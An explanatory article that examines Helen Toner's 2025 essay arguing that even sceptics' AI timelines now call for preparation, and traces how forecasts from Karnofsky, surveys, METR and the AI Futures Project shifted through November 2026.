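# Helen Toner's essay on how "long" AI timelines became short

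## What Toner argued, and where the argument came from

*"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) is an essay by Helen Toner, an artificial intelligence (AI) policy researcher and former board member of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Toner argues that even cautious forecasts of when AI will become about as capable as people have moved too close to the present to justify waiting. Many people considered sceptics now expect such systems in ten or twenty years. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, that was the forecast of people who expected fast progress.

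Toner published the essay on 1 April 2025 as the first post of her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, with the subtitle "The prospect of reaching human-level AI in the 2030s should be jarring". She published two more posts that week, one on whether developers can steer AI systems at all and one on how to deal with misuse. On the About page, she calls the newsletter an experiment in thinking in public, with room for more speculative ideas than she publishes in her regular job. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, later recorded the essay for its audio series of course readings.

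Toner compares what two communities believe, and she has worked in both. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), a statement for a US Senate hearing, she said she had worked on AI policy for eight years, since about 2016. She was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, and the first piece of evidence in her essay is a post from its website. She left that role before 2019, when she helped found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University in Washington. From 2021 to November 2023 she also sat on the nonprofit board that governs OpenAI.

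### Timelines and "human-level AI"

An AI timeline is a forecast of how long it will take AI to reach a given level of ability or effect. Timelines are called short or long depending on how soon the forecaster expects advanced AI, but forecasters seldom specify the same level. Most refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Toner described to the senators as AI "roughly as smart as a human", adding that experts differ greatly over what would count.

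Toner mostly avoids the term AGI because she thinks it "tends to confuse more than it clarifies". She instead writes "human-level AI" or "advanced AI", which are vaguer, and she wants that vagueness. A reader who sees "human-level AI" will ask "human-level at what?" and how anyone would measure it. She thinks those are good questions so long as nobody uses them to deny that the systems are getting smarter and more capable.

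The philosopher Toby Ord defends loose terms of this kind in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay from Forethought. He imagines hikers who see a mountain rising into cloud and sensibly plan to rope themselves together inside it, even though none of them will be able to name the step at which they entered. Such a term is most useful when the threshold is far away and least useful near it, and Ord thinks AI is now close to it. A February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that existing systems already amount to AGI. Ord would set the bar somewhat higher, but he accepts that this is debatable.

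The looseness is a particular problem for Toner because she compares forecasts from before ChatGPT with forecasts from 2025, and the comparison works only if the forecasters have roughly the same thing in mind. One person may be picturing software that can do most office jobs, and another a machine that can do original physics. Their dates could be twenty years apart even if they agreed about the pace of progress. Ord gives the same warning about comparing estimates, and Toner's wording doesn't remove the problem.

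### The argument

Toner's reasoning runs in four steps.

1. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines said there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years. Preparations could themselves take years or decades, so work on them had to begin right away. People with long timelines answered that there was no evidence of AI getting very advanced within, say, 30 years. They wanted attention on the problems of existing systems, such as bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions.
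2. That was a sensible dispute. Each side's advice fitted its forecast.
3. Both sides have since moved. People with short timelines now talk of a few years, and many sceptics talk of 10 or 20.
4. So even the sceptics' dates call for preparation, and it no longer works to dismiss the subject as science fiction.

Toner takes no position on who was right in the old dispute. As she tells it, people with long timelines never denied that an enormously consequential technology would deserve preparation if it were two decades away, but they thought it was further off than that. A sceptic who now says "fifteen years" has therefore given up the only reason for refusing to prepare.

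The concession goes further than the old advocates' claim, which was only that advanced AI *might* come within 10 or 20 years. Ord, retelling Toner's argument, writes that many staunch proponents of long timelines say human-level AI *will* come in that time. Someone who names a year as the expected date usually thinks the odds are about even that it will happen by then, and people have long bought insurance against much less likely events.

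This argument relies on what the other side admits, so readers need not trust company executives' forecasts or hold any view on how far current methods can go. In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Stefan Schubert (2026) uses measurements to reach a similar conclusion, that sceptics can no longer dismiss short or medium timelines as speculation. He cites growth in what customers pay for AI and the work of METR, an organisation that tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. METR estimated at the time that this length was doubling every three months. A commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, objected that a trend can't be used to predict anything until someone explains what drives it and why it should continue.

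That objection does not apply to Toner, because she does not extrapolate a trend. But her conclusion fails if the sceptics do not hold the dates she attributes to them, or if a date twenty years away does not call for action today. A reader of her essay on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned the dates straight away, suggesting that long timelines had shortened only among people in tech circles. Two months earlier, the reader wrote, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon do their jobs, and they had laughed.

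### The 2016 post

As evidence of where the debate used to stand, Toner cites a May 2016 blog post by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, which was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. By her count, he used 8,500 words to justify a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. In the post, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) estimated the chance as "at least 10%" within 20 years. He called that estimate moderately robust, but the only figure he would defend with high confidence was 1%.

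His forecast was about "transformative AI", by which he meant AI that brings on a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He spelled out three ways a system could qualify:

- It could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that transforms the world.
- It could take over, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of the world's wages.
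- It could itself be the transforming technology, for instance in surveillance or weapons.

A system could meet this standard and still lack many human abilities. Karnofsky mostly intended it as an easier bar than AGI. Toner's paraphrase, "advanced AI", obscures this difference, but it supports her argument, because even for the easier target Karnofsky, a sympathetic and well-informed writer, would commit only to a 10% chance in 2016.

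He reached this view mainly through conversations, because he thought surveys of experts and extrapolations of computing power were of little help. He worked with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were all friends and early in their careers. They looked first at recent results from deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data. In a standard image-recognition contest, the best team's error rate had dropped from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% rate of a trained human. Two months before the post appeared, the program AlphaGo had won four games out of five against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world.

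Karnofsky then asked what kind of progress was still missing. Each human intellectual skill might need its own algorithm, in which case AI would advance through a very large number of specialised insights, or a few general methods might be enough for most skills. He found the state of neuroscience and AI research compatible with both possibilities. If general methods are enough, he reasoned, one to three more breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning might be sufficient. The advisers and three other young researchers listed "core open problems", things that people can do and machines could not. The list was not obviously long, and no item on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the group's guesses put the chance at 10% or more within 20 years.

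He acknowledged that the conversations were undocumented and the advisers were not a representative sample, and he did not expect to convince an outsider. He also conceded that researchers had badly overestimated the pace of AI at least once before, though he saw little sign that they had done so after the mid-1970s. To show that he had chosen 10% carefully, he compared it with his estimates for less likely developments. For example, he gave at most a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within the same 20 years.

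Karnofsky's post is good evidence for Toner's picture of the old debate. Some of its 8,500 words define terms and discuss other potentially world-changing events, but the hedging and appeals to private discussion are what one would expect from someone who knows his audience will resist the forecast. Open Philanthropy restated the forecast in a later note and called its view of the coming decades "very contentious". Amodei went on to lead the AI company Anthropic. Ord reports that by January 2025 Amodei was saying that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

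### How bold was the old view?

Toner's opening sentence claims more than her post supports. She writes that it used to be bold to claim that anything like human-level AI might appear at any time in the first half of the century, but this wasn't a bold claim among AI researchers who answered surveys. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2014) asked four groups when they expected machines to be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, assuming no major disruption to science. Each respondent gave the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of this. The median year for a 50% chance fell between 2040 and 2050 in every group. Among respondents from a list of the field's most cited authors, the median year was 2024 for a 10% chance and 2050 for a 50% chance.

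Karnofsky cited this survey. His own forecast was twelve years later, even though it was for an easier target. He still put little weight on the answers, because he suspected that people had written down whatever came to mind, and that those who replied might be unusually enthusiastic about AI. The averages also suggest that the replies were scattered. For the most cited authors, the mean year for a 50% chance was 2072, more than two decades after the median, which happens when a minority gives very distant dates.

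Some prominent researchers did talk like the long-timelines side in Toner's essay. Karnofsky quotes Andrew Ng, who compared work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars and thought the danger might be hundreds or thousands of years away. But the typical survey respondent was somewhere between her two camps, giving advanced AI a small chance of arriving within about ten years and even odds by around the middle of the century. "Bold" fairly describes what it took to get a funder or a government to act on such a date, but it describes researchers' private guesses poorly.

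### The Senate testimony

Toner had made much of her case to the US Senate six months before the essay, at a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on insiders' perspectives on AI on 17 September 2024. She said that policy circles tended to treat AGI as "a science-fiction pipe dream or a marketing ploy", while scientists and engineers at the leading companies were seriously pursuing it. Many of them, she said, thought it achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some in as little as one to three. Even if the shortest estimates proved wrong, human-level AI in the next decade or two was "a real possibility that necessitates significant preparatory action now". She then listed light-touch policies, beginning with transparency rules for developers.

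Toner told the committee that she had no idea how long there was to prepare, that experts disagreed wildly about what to expect, and that there was no neutral way to decide between them. That last point partly explains the essay. If nobody can settle which forecast is right, it makes sense to look for a conclusion that follows from all of them.

Toner drew the same conclusion on both occasions but attributed the "10 or 20 years" to different people. In September 2024 she said it was the view of many insiders, which a senator could have discounted because insiders have every professional reason to believe in their own project. In April 2025 she attributed it to the doubters. Both statements can be true, since the insiders called AGI *achievable* within that time and some of them expected it far sooner. The later version is much harder to dismiss, because a sceptic has nothing to gain by bringing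 the date forward.

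## What "short" and "long" mean, and how far they moved

Toner no longer describes herself as having short timelines, but she still considers advanced AI likely enough to call for a lot of thought and preparation. In Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, a podcast episode recorded shortly before her essay came out, the host Nathan Labenz asked whether she had always been a short-timelines person. She said no, then added that she probably had been by the standards of the mid-2010s, when she started working on AI. She thought then that very advanced systems were likely enough in the next couple of decades, or at least in her lifetime, to be worth preparing for. She stopped using the label because, as she understood it, by 2025 it meant expecting superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before the end of the 2020s, and she was much less sure of that.

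"Short" and "long" describe someone's forecast relative to other forecasts at the time, so the label can change even if the person's forecast doesn't. The event being forecast has also changed. In Toner's account, people in the 2010s asked when somebody would build "very advanced systems", and by 2025 they were asking about superintelligence, which is harder to build. Comparing only the dates therefore understates how far the short end has moved.

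### What a single date leaves out

Readers can't tell from a date alone what the AI is supposed to be able to do, how likely the forecaster thinks it is to arrive by then, or how much sooner or later it could plausibly arrive.

In 2016 Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, by 2036. In 2025 Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave the full automation of remote work a 50% chance within 20 years, by 2045. Ord's Forethought essay uses Erdil as its example of long timelines. If Karnofsky's figure was close to 10%, Erdil's was five times as high, even though Karnofsky was making a bold claim for 2016 and Erdil was a sceptic by the standards of 2025.

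The gap looks even larger as a yearly rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of the event is the same every year. Then a 10% chance over 20 years is about 0.5% a year, and at that rate it would take more than 130 years to reach even odds. A 50% chance over 20 years is about 3.4% a year. Karnofsky did not assume a constant rate, and his median may have been far earlier than this calculation suggests, but it can't be inferred from his 10% figure. Among the highly cited researchers Müller and Bostrom surveyed, the typical 10% date was 26 years earlier than the typical 50% date.

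Karnofsky and Erdil were also forecasting different events. Karnofsky's transformative AI could qualify through surveillance or weapons alone. Erdil's milestone leaves out physical work but requires AI to do every remote job that people can do. Software that capable could presumably also do most of a scientist's desk work, so Erdil's milestone looks harder to reach. If it is, he should give Karnofsky's milestone a better than even chance by 2045, and the fivefold gap is, if anything, too small. This is a judgement based on the definitions, since neither man gave a probability for the other's event.

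By late 2026 the word "timelines" covered an even wider range of events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six, including the first system with some particular ability, the first real effect on the physical world, the moment when AI takes over AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. He thinks people now usually mean some form of superintelligence. Years could separate the first of the six events from the last, so two people who quote the same year may have very different expectations.

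### Why different medians can overlap

The spread of a forecast matters as much as its median. Ord reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the best-known advocate of short timelines. The forecast is for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As of early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year (the mode) was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of it happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

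Forecasts of this kind are nearly always skewed. The event can't happen before today but could be delayed for a very long time, so the probability rises steeply to an early peak and then declines over decades. Ord's own forecast has the same shape but is wider. He is forecasting AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100.

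Kokotajlo and Ord each consider the other's median date possible, though Kokotajlo's is eight years earlier and most readers would put the two men in different camps. Kokotajlo gave a 24% chance to dates after January 2037, which is about where Ord's median falls. Ord gives about a 20% chance to the next five years, a period that contains Kokotajlo's median. Ord thinks much of the public quarrel comes from people describing different parts of the same probability distribution. His own forecast supports both the worried claim that the world could change within a few years and the more conservative reply that 10 to 20 years is likelier.

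Ord and Kokotajlo might disagree partly because they are forecasting different milestones. In August 2026, three members of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Kokotajlo works with, published separate forecasts for the same event, so different milestones can't explain their disagreement. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the "Automated Coder", the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

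| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The 10% dates are five months apart, and the 90% dates are forty years apart. All three forecasts allow for the possibility that it could happen very soon, but they differ on how long it might take if it doesn't. The medians understate that difference because they are only about two years apart.

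The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, also has a wide forecast. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out its position. The institute would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. The later end of that range is close to the dates given by the people Toner calls sceptics.

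### The short end from 2025 to mid-2026

Company leaders made the boldest public forecasts of early 2025. Ord recounts that Amodei, a month after his January forecast, said systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come "possibly" by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". This statement is more useful than the January one because it gives an outer limit as well as a likely date. Its range is also unusually narrow, leaving almost no room for the long tail that Kokotajlo allows. Like other insiders, Amodei had a professional stake in his forecast.

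Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, don't have that problem. Ord cites a graph from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in which the average predicted time until AGI drops from about 50 years to about 5 over a five-year period. The passage of time accounts for only 5 years of that drop, so users moved their predicted date about 40 years earlier. This is the clearest support for Toner's claim that forecasts moved a long way, although people who choose to forecast AI on a website are not a sample of experts or of the public.

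The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts both earlier and later. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. A few years earlier, 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. His median was later by the time the scenario came out, and by around the start of 2026 he did not expect even the Automated Coder until late 2029. Lifland's median was early 2032.

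The timelines then shortened again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forward to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030, after they raised their estimates of how fast METR's measure of task length was growing. Kokotajlo had thought that a model would need to handle three-year tasks with 80% reliability before a company could do without its programmers. After seeing what one new model could do, he cut that to one year. By August his median was November 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared events with the group's own scenario and first found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Later data raised this to about 75%.

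The August update added a simple calculation that shows how sensitive such dates are. It uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a programmer. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the calculation tracks the excess over 1, which Kokotajlo assumed doubles every five months. He put the current uplift at 2 and took 20 as the level at which the Automated Coder arrives. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

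Other starting values give quite different dates. In an internal survey at Anthropic, staff estimated their uplift at about 4, which moves the date to about September 2027. METR had measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 gives a date of about May 2029. Lifland and colleagues suspect that the Anthropic staff overestimate their uplift. Uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers *today* is therefore enough to shift the forecast by 20 months, even without any disagreement about the future.

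### November 2026

The forecasts moved again in November, mainly because of one investigation. From mid-August to late October, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR does not take payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

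The public can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Even so, the finding surprised some well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and by Mowshowitz's account METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

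Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling might matter so much. In her account, a model's capability depends on the computing power used in training and the quality of its algorithms. If capability is growing twice as fast and extra computing power isn't the reason, the algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In her simple model, the two matter equally and output rises with the square root of labour, so making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. She raises this to about ten, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and the rest take more work. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. If better models then speed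 up the research that produces the next ones, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

The extrapolation depends on its assumptions, and Cotra calls the figure of ten very uncertain. Agreement with the staff's own reports only weakly supports the extrapolation if those reports tend to be too high.

The AI Futures Project went further. In August, Kokotajlo had given an even chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, meaning AI so good at research that a company would choose it over the best human researchers working without AI. Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all six of them now thought such an AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive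 before 2028. They interpreted METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They name METR's assessment as the biggest influence on the change. They also offer several simple extrapolations in support, which mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. These rely heavily on Anthropic's data about itself, so they are not independent of one another. They also admit that they posted in a hurry and don't yet know why their model had been wrong. They have now moved their dates by two years in one direction and then by as much in the other, so they may well move them again.

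Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down, and the risk of an AI takeover in that time at nearer 10% than 1%. The episode's headline was that such AI could be 12 months away. That is fair given his estimate, but Christiano still thinks it more likely than not that the year will pass without superintelligence.

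Patel's own timeline also shortened. His earlier median was 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person, and he had argued for a year and a half that lacking this ability held the models back. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says he expects superintelligence by 2030, an earlier date for a harder milestone. In 2025 that would have fit Toner's description of short timelines exactly. By late November 2026 it was a moderate position among the people he interviews.

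Most of the new forecasts raise the *chance* of a very early date without making it the expected one, though their tone suggests that "short" has moved again, to one or two years. The mathematician Olle Häggström's post on Christiano's interview, *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), echoes Toner's title and says enormous changes may well come "within months rather than years". Mowshowitz thinks anyone who gives superintelligence in 2027 a negligible chance is clearly mistaken, but he puts the chance of even a superhuman AI researcher that year at slightly under 50% and worries that some people now treat 2027 as the default. Only the AI Futures Project puts the odds of such an early date above even, and it does so firmly only for AI that automates AI research.

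The other end of the debate has moved too. At the end of November, Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed their differences on the same podcast, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil's median for full automation was now 2040. He gave about a 20% chance that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil was the more sceptical of the two, but his 20% was still double the 10% that Karnofsky had given an easier milestone, and it covered a little over two years instead of 20.

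## Do sceptics expect advanced AI within twenty years?

Toner's argument depends on the dates sceptics give, but several of the best-known sceptics say much more about the faults of today's systems than about when better ones will arrive. One example is Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. He thinks large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are a dead end, but he has also said that human-level AI could come "quite possibly within a decade".

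Taken alone, that remark puts him well inside Toner's 10 to 20 years, but LeCun has also said that advanced AI could take far longer. In a March 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he said machines still lacked several things, including a large associative memory and the ability to reason and to plan at several levels of detail. He said getting all of it to work together would take "at least a decade and probably much more", because researchers would run into problems they had not yet seen. While at Meta, he also ruled out AGI within five years, as reported in The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun says he expects AGI "clearly not in the next 5 years"*, and on another occasion he put human-level AI "years to decades" away.

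Yann LeCun was no more optimistic in 2026. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he said in an April talk that "at the very best", researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it. He expected it to be harder than people think, as it had been for 70 years.

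LeCun's remarks conflict if each is read as a single date, but they are consistent with a wide forecast that gives a real chance of success in about ten years and a large chance of a much longer wait. None of them gives a median, so they support the claim that a prominent sceptic won't rule out human-level AI within 20 years, but not the stronger claim that he expects it by then. He now also has a commercial interest in the question, because his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build "world models", systems that predict the results of an action and use those predictions to plan. That gives him a reason to call LLMs a dead end and a reason not to tell investors that the goal is 50 years away.

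It is even less clear whether Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of LLMs, belongs among Toner's sceptics. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not exist by the end of 2029. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) lists him among the people who declared late that year that scaling was dead and AGI was not coming soon. He could hold both views and still expect AGI in 2040.

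### Doubting the method and doubting the date

A reader of Toner's newsletter objected that expert surveys contradict her, and cited one by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In its March 2025 report, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The reader said this "implies longer timelines". Fortune (2025) took the result as a sign that most academics in the field agreed with LeCun.

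The AAAI question was about current approaches and not about dates, so a respondent who thinks those approaches will fail may expect a better one in three years or in sixty. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade at Davos in January 2026, but not from models built exactly like today's, according to Fortune (2026). He thought "one or two more breakthroughs" might be needed, and named learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory and better planning as gaps. LeCun lists similar gaps but gives much later dates.

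The reader's inference has some merit, because a breakthrough that nobody has made yet takes time. A person who thinks one is necessary should usually give a later date than a person who doesn't, but the survey can't show how much later. Karnofsky assumed in 2016 that one to three more breakthroughs might be needed, and still estimated at least a 10% chance of advanced AI within 20 years. The meaning of "current approaches" can also shift, since a respondent could count a new training technique either as more scaling or as the missing breakthrough.

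François Chollet, who created a well-known test of general intelligence for AI, has a reputation for scepticism about optimistic forecasts. *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) reports that by 2025 he was saying his own timelines had become shorter, because researchers had made big progress on what he had considered the main obstacles.

### Erdil's case for twenty years

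Ege Erdil most closely matches the sceptic in Toner's argument because he gives a date and explains how he arrived at it. In an essay for Epoch AI, published soon after *AI 2027*, he gave a median estimate of 20 years until remote work is fully automated, with around a 30% chance of it happening within 10 years.

No benchmark measures the ability to do all remote work, so he extrapolated the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. As the endpoint, he took the earnings of Americans in jobs that can be done from home, about $7.4 trillion a year, and scaled them up to roughly $20 trillion for the world. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annualised revenue had grown in a straight line, by about $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries.

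Erdil thought the most likely path lay between the two, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubled. For example, if revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year, the whole process takes seven years at a constant growth rate, but about 26 if the rate falls by 30% with each doubling. He cited the internet industry as a precedent. Its revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000.

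People with short timelines reply that AI will speed up its own development long before it can do every office job. Erdil doubted this. He thought a researcher's job was about as messy as other remote work, so AI would not master it much earlier. He also argued that research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour, so adding millions of automated researchers would soon stop helping. He called these arguments "not very strong" and gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times faster for at least a few months without much growth in the stock of chips.

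Erdil also arrived at 20 years by estimating how much computing power AI would need. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at online research. He expected this advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on tasks that evolution has equipped people to do well. Automating all remote work would then need roughly as much computing power as the human brains now doing it. He calculated that if chip prices kept falling at the same pace and the world spent $10 trillion a year, data centres would have about ten times the computing power of all human brains in 20 years. That is about 25,000 times what Nvidia's data-centre chips supplied at the end of 2024.

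One commenter objected that Nvidia's sales measure what companies spend on AI, not what they get from it, which would make even Erdil's forecast too early. Revenue from AI has since grown very fast. Erdil estimated that the whole industry was probably earning in the low tens of billions of dollars a year in 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites an annualised $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic alone by July 2026. Erdil had forecast 20 years rather than 8 because he expected a slowdown, but that revenue did not show one, and by November 2026 his median had moved to 2040.

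### Sceptics with much later dates

Some people give dates far outside Toner's window. Erdil says the Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus still believes advanced AI might be more than 100 years away. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, published dated predictions in January 2018. He expected no robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048. He did not expect to see in his lifetime, by which he meant before 2050, a robot that understood people as well as a six-year-old does. For Martin Ford's book *Architects of Intelligence*, published later that year, Brooks gave 2200 as the year when there would be an even chance of AGI.

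Brooks made these forecasts before ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of what long timelines used to be than of what they became. Nordhaus is the stronger counterexample because Erdil was describing a view still held in 2025. Toner wrote of "many" sceptics, and a few exceptions don't refute that. But her argument doesn't work against people who sincerely expect advanced AI to take another century, since they haven't conceded that it is close.

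### What the surveys found

Surveys reach people who never argue about timelines in public. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked about two milestones, assuming that science continued without disruption. AI Impacts, the research group behind it, defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. "Full automation of labor" means that, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do the job better and more cheaply than human workers.

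The Forecasting Research Institute has questioned superforecasters twice. Its 2022 tournament asked about "advanced AI", and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* summarises the answers. The institute now runs a standing panel called LEAP, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists as well as successful forecasters. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May of that year. Panellists said when they expected AI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this would happen this century.

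| Who answered | Milestone | Median date | Years away when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Advanced AI | 2060 | 38 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | 24 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | 2116 | 93 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI above the 90th percentile in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050 | 24 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 | 21 |

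Apart from the forecast for every occupation, all the results since 2023 fall just outside Toner's window. The LEAP question sets a very demanding milestone, since AI could match a typical professional in most fields years before it beat the best tenth in all of them. But the question also assumes that the milestone will be reached this century, so the unconditional medians could be later. The survey did not ask about human-level AI in Toner's looser sense, but it's reasonable to conclude that the typical panellist thinks it about as likely as not within 20 years.

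The 2023 figures are hard to use because they are inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so AI that did every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. Yet the researchers put the date for every occupation at 2116, 69 years after the date for every task. People can cite 2116 as evidence that AI researchers have long timelines, or cite the 10% chance the researchers gave to AI doing every task by 2027 as evidence of short ones. The change from the previous year's survey is more useful. Between the two surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's release, the date for every task moved 13 years earlier and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier.

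### Is it only people in technology?

In a comment under Toner's essay, a forum reader who thought timelines had shortened only in tech circles said that physicists had laughed and replied "not in our lifetimes". The reader suggested that either the physicists might not know what the latest AI could do, or people in technology might not know how hard physics is and so underestimate the work remaining.

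This is partly right. Erdil, who is a sceptic by the standards of the AI field, wrote that "most people in the world" would consider his 20-year timeline quite aggressive. But Toner was describing the two sides of a policy debate about AI, and physicists were never one of those sides. The LEAP panel is a better test because its economists and policy researchers also work outside AI companies. With this wider group, the dates fall in the late 2040s, which is later than is common in the industry but far short of "not in our lifetimes" for most people now working.

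Experts in a field can also misjudge how soon AI will be useful in it. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict it, and Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

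### Always twenty years away

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of any work a man can do. For *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. The experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed. LeCun complained in 2024 that he had been hearing for 12 to 15 years that AGI was just around the corner.

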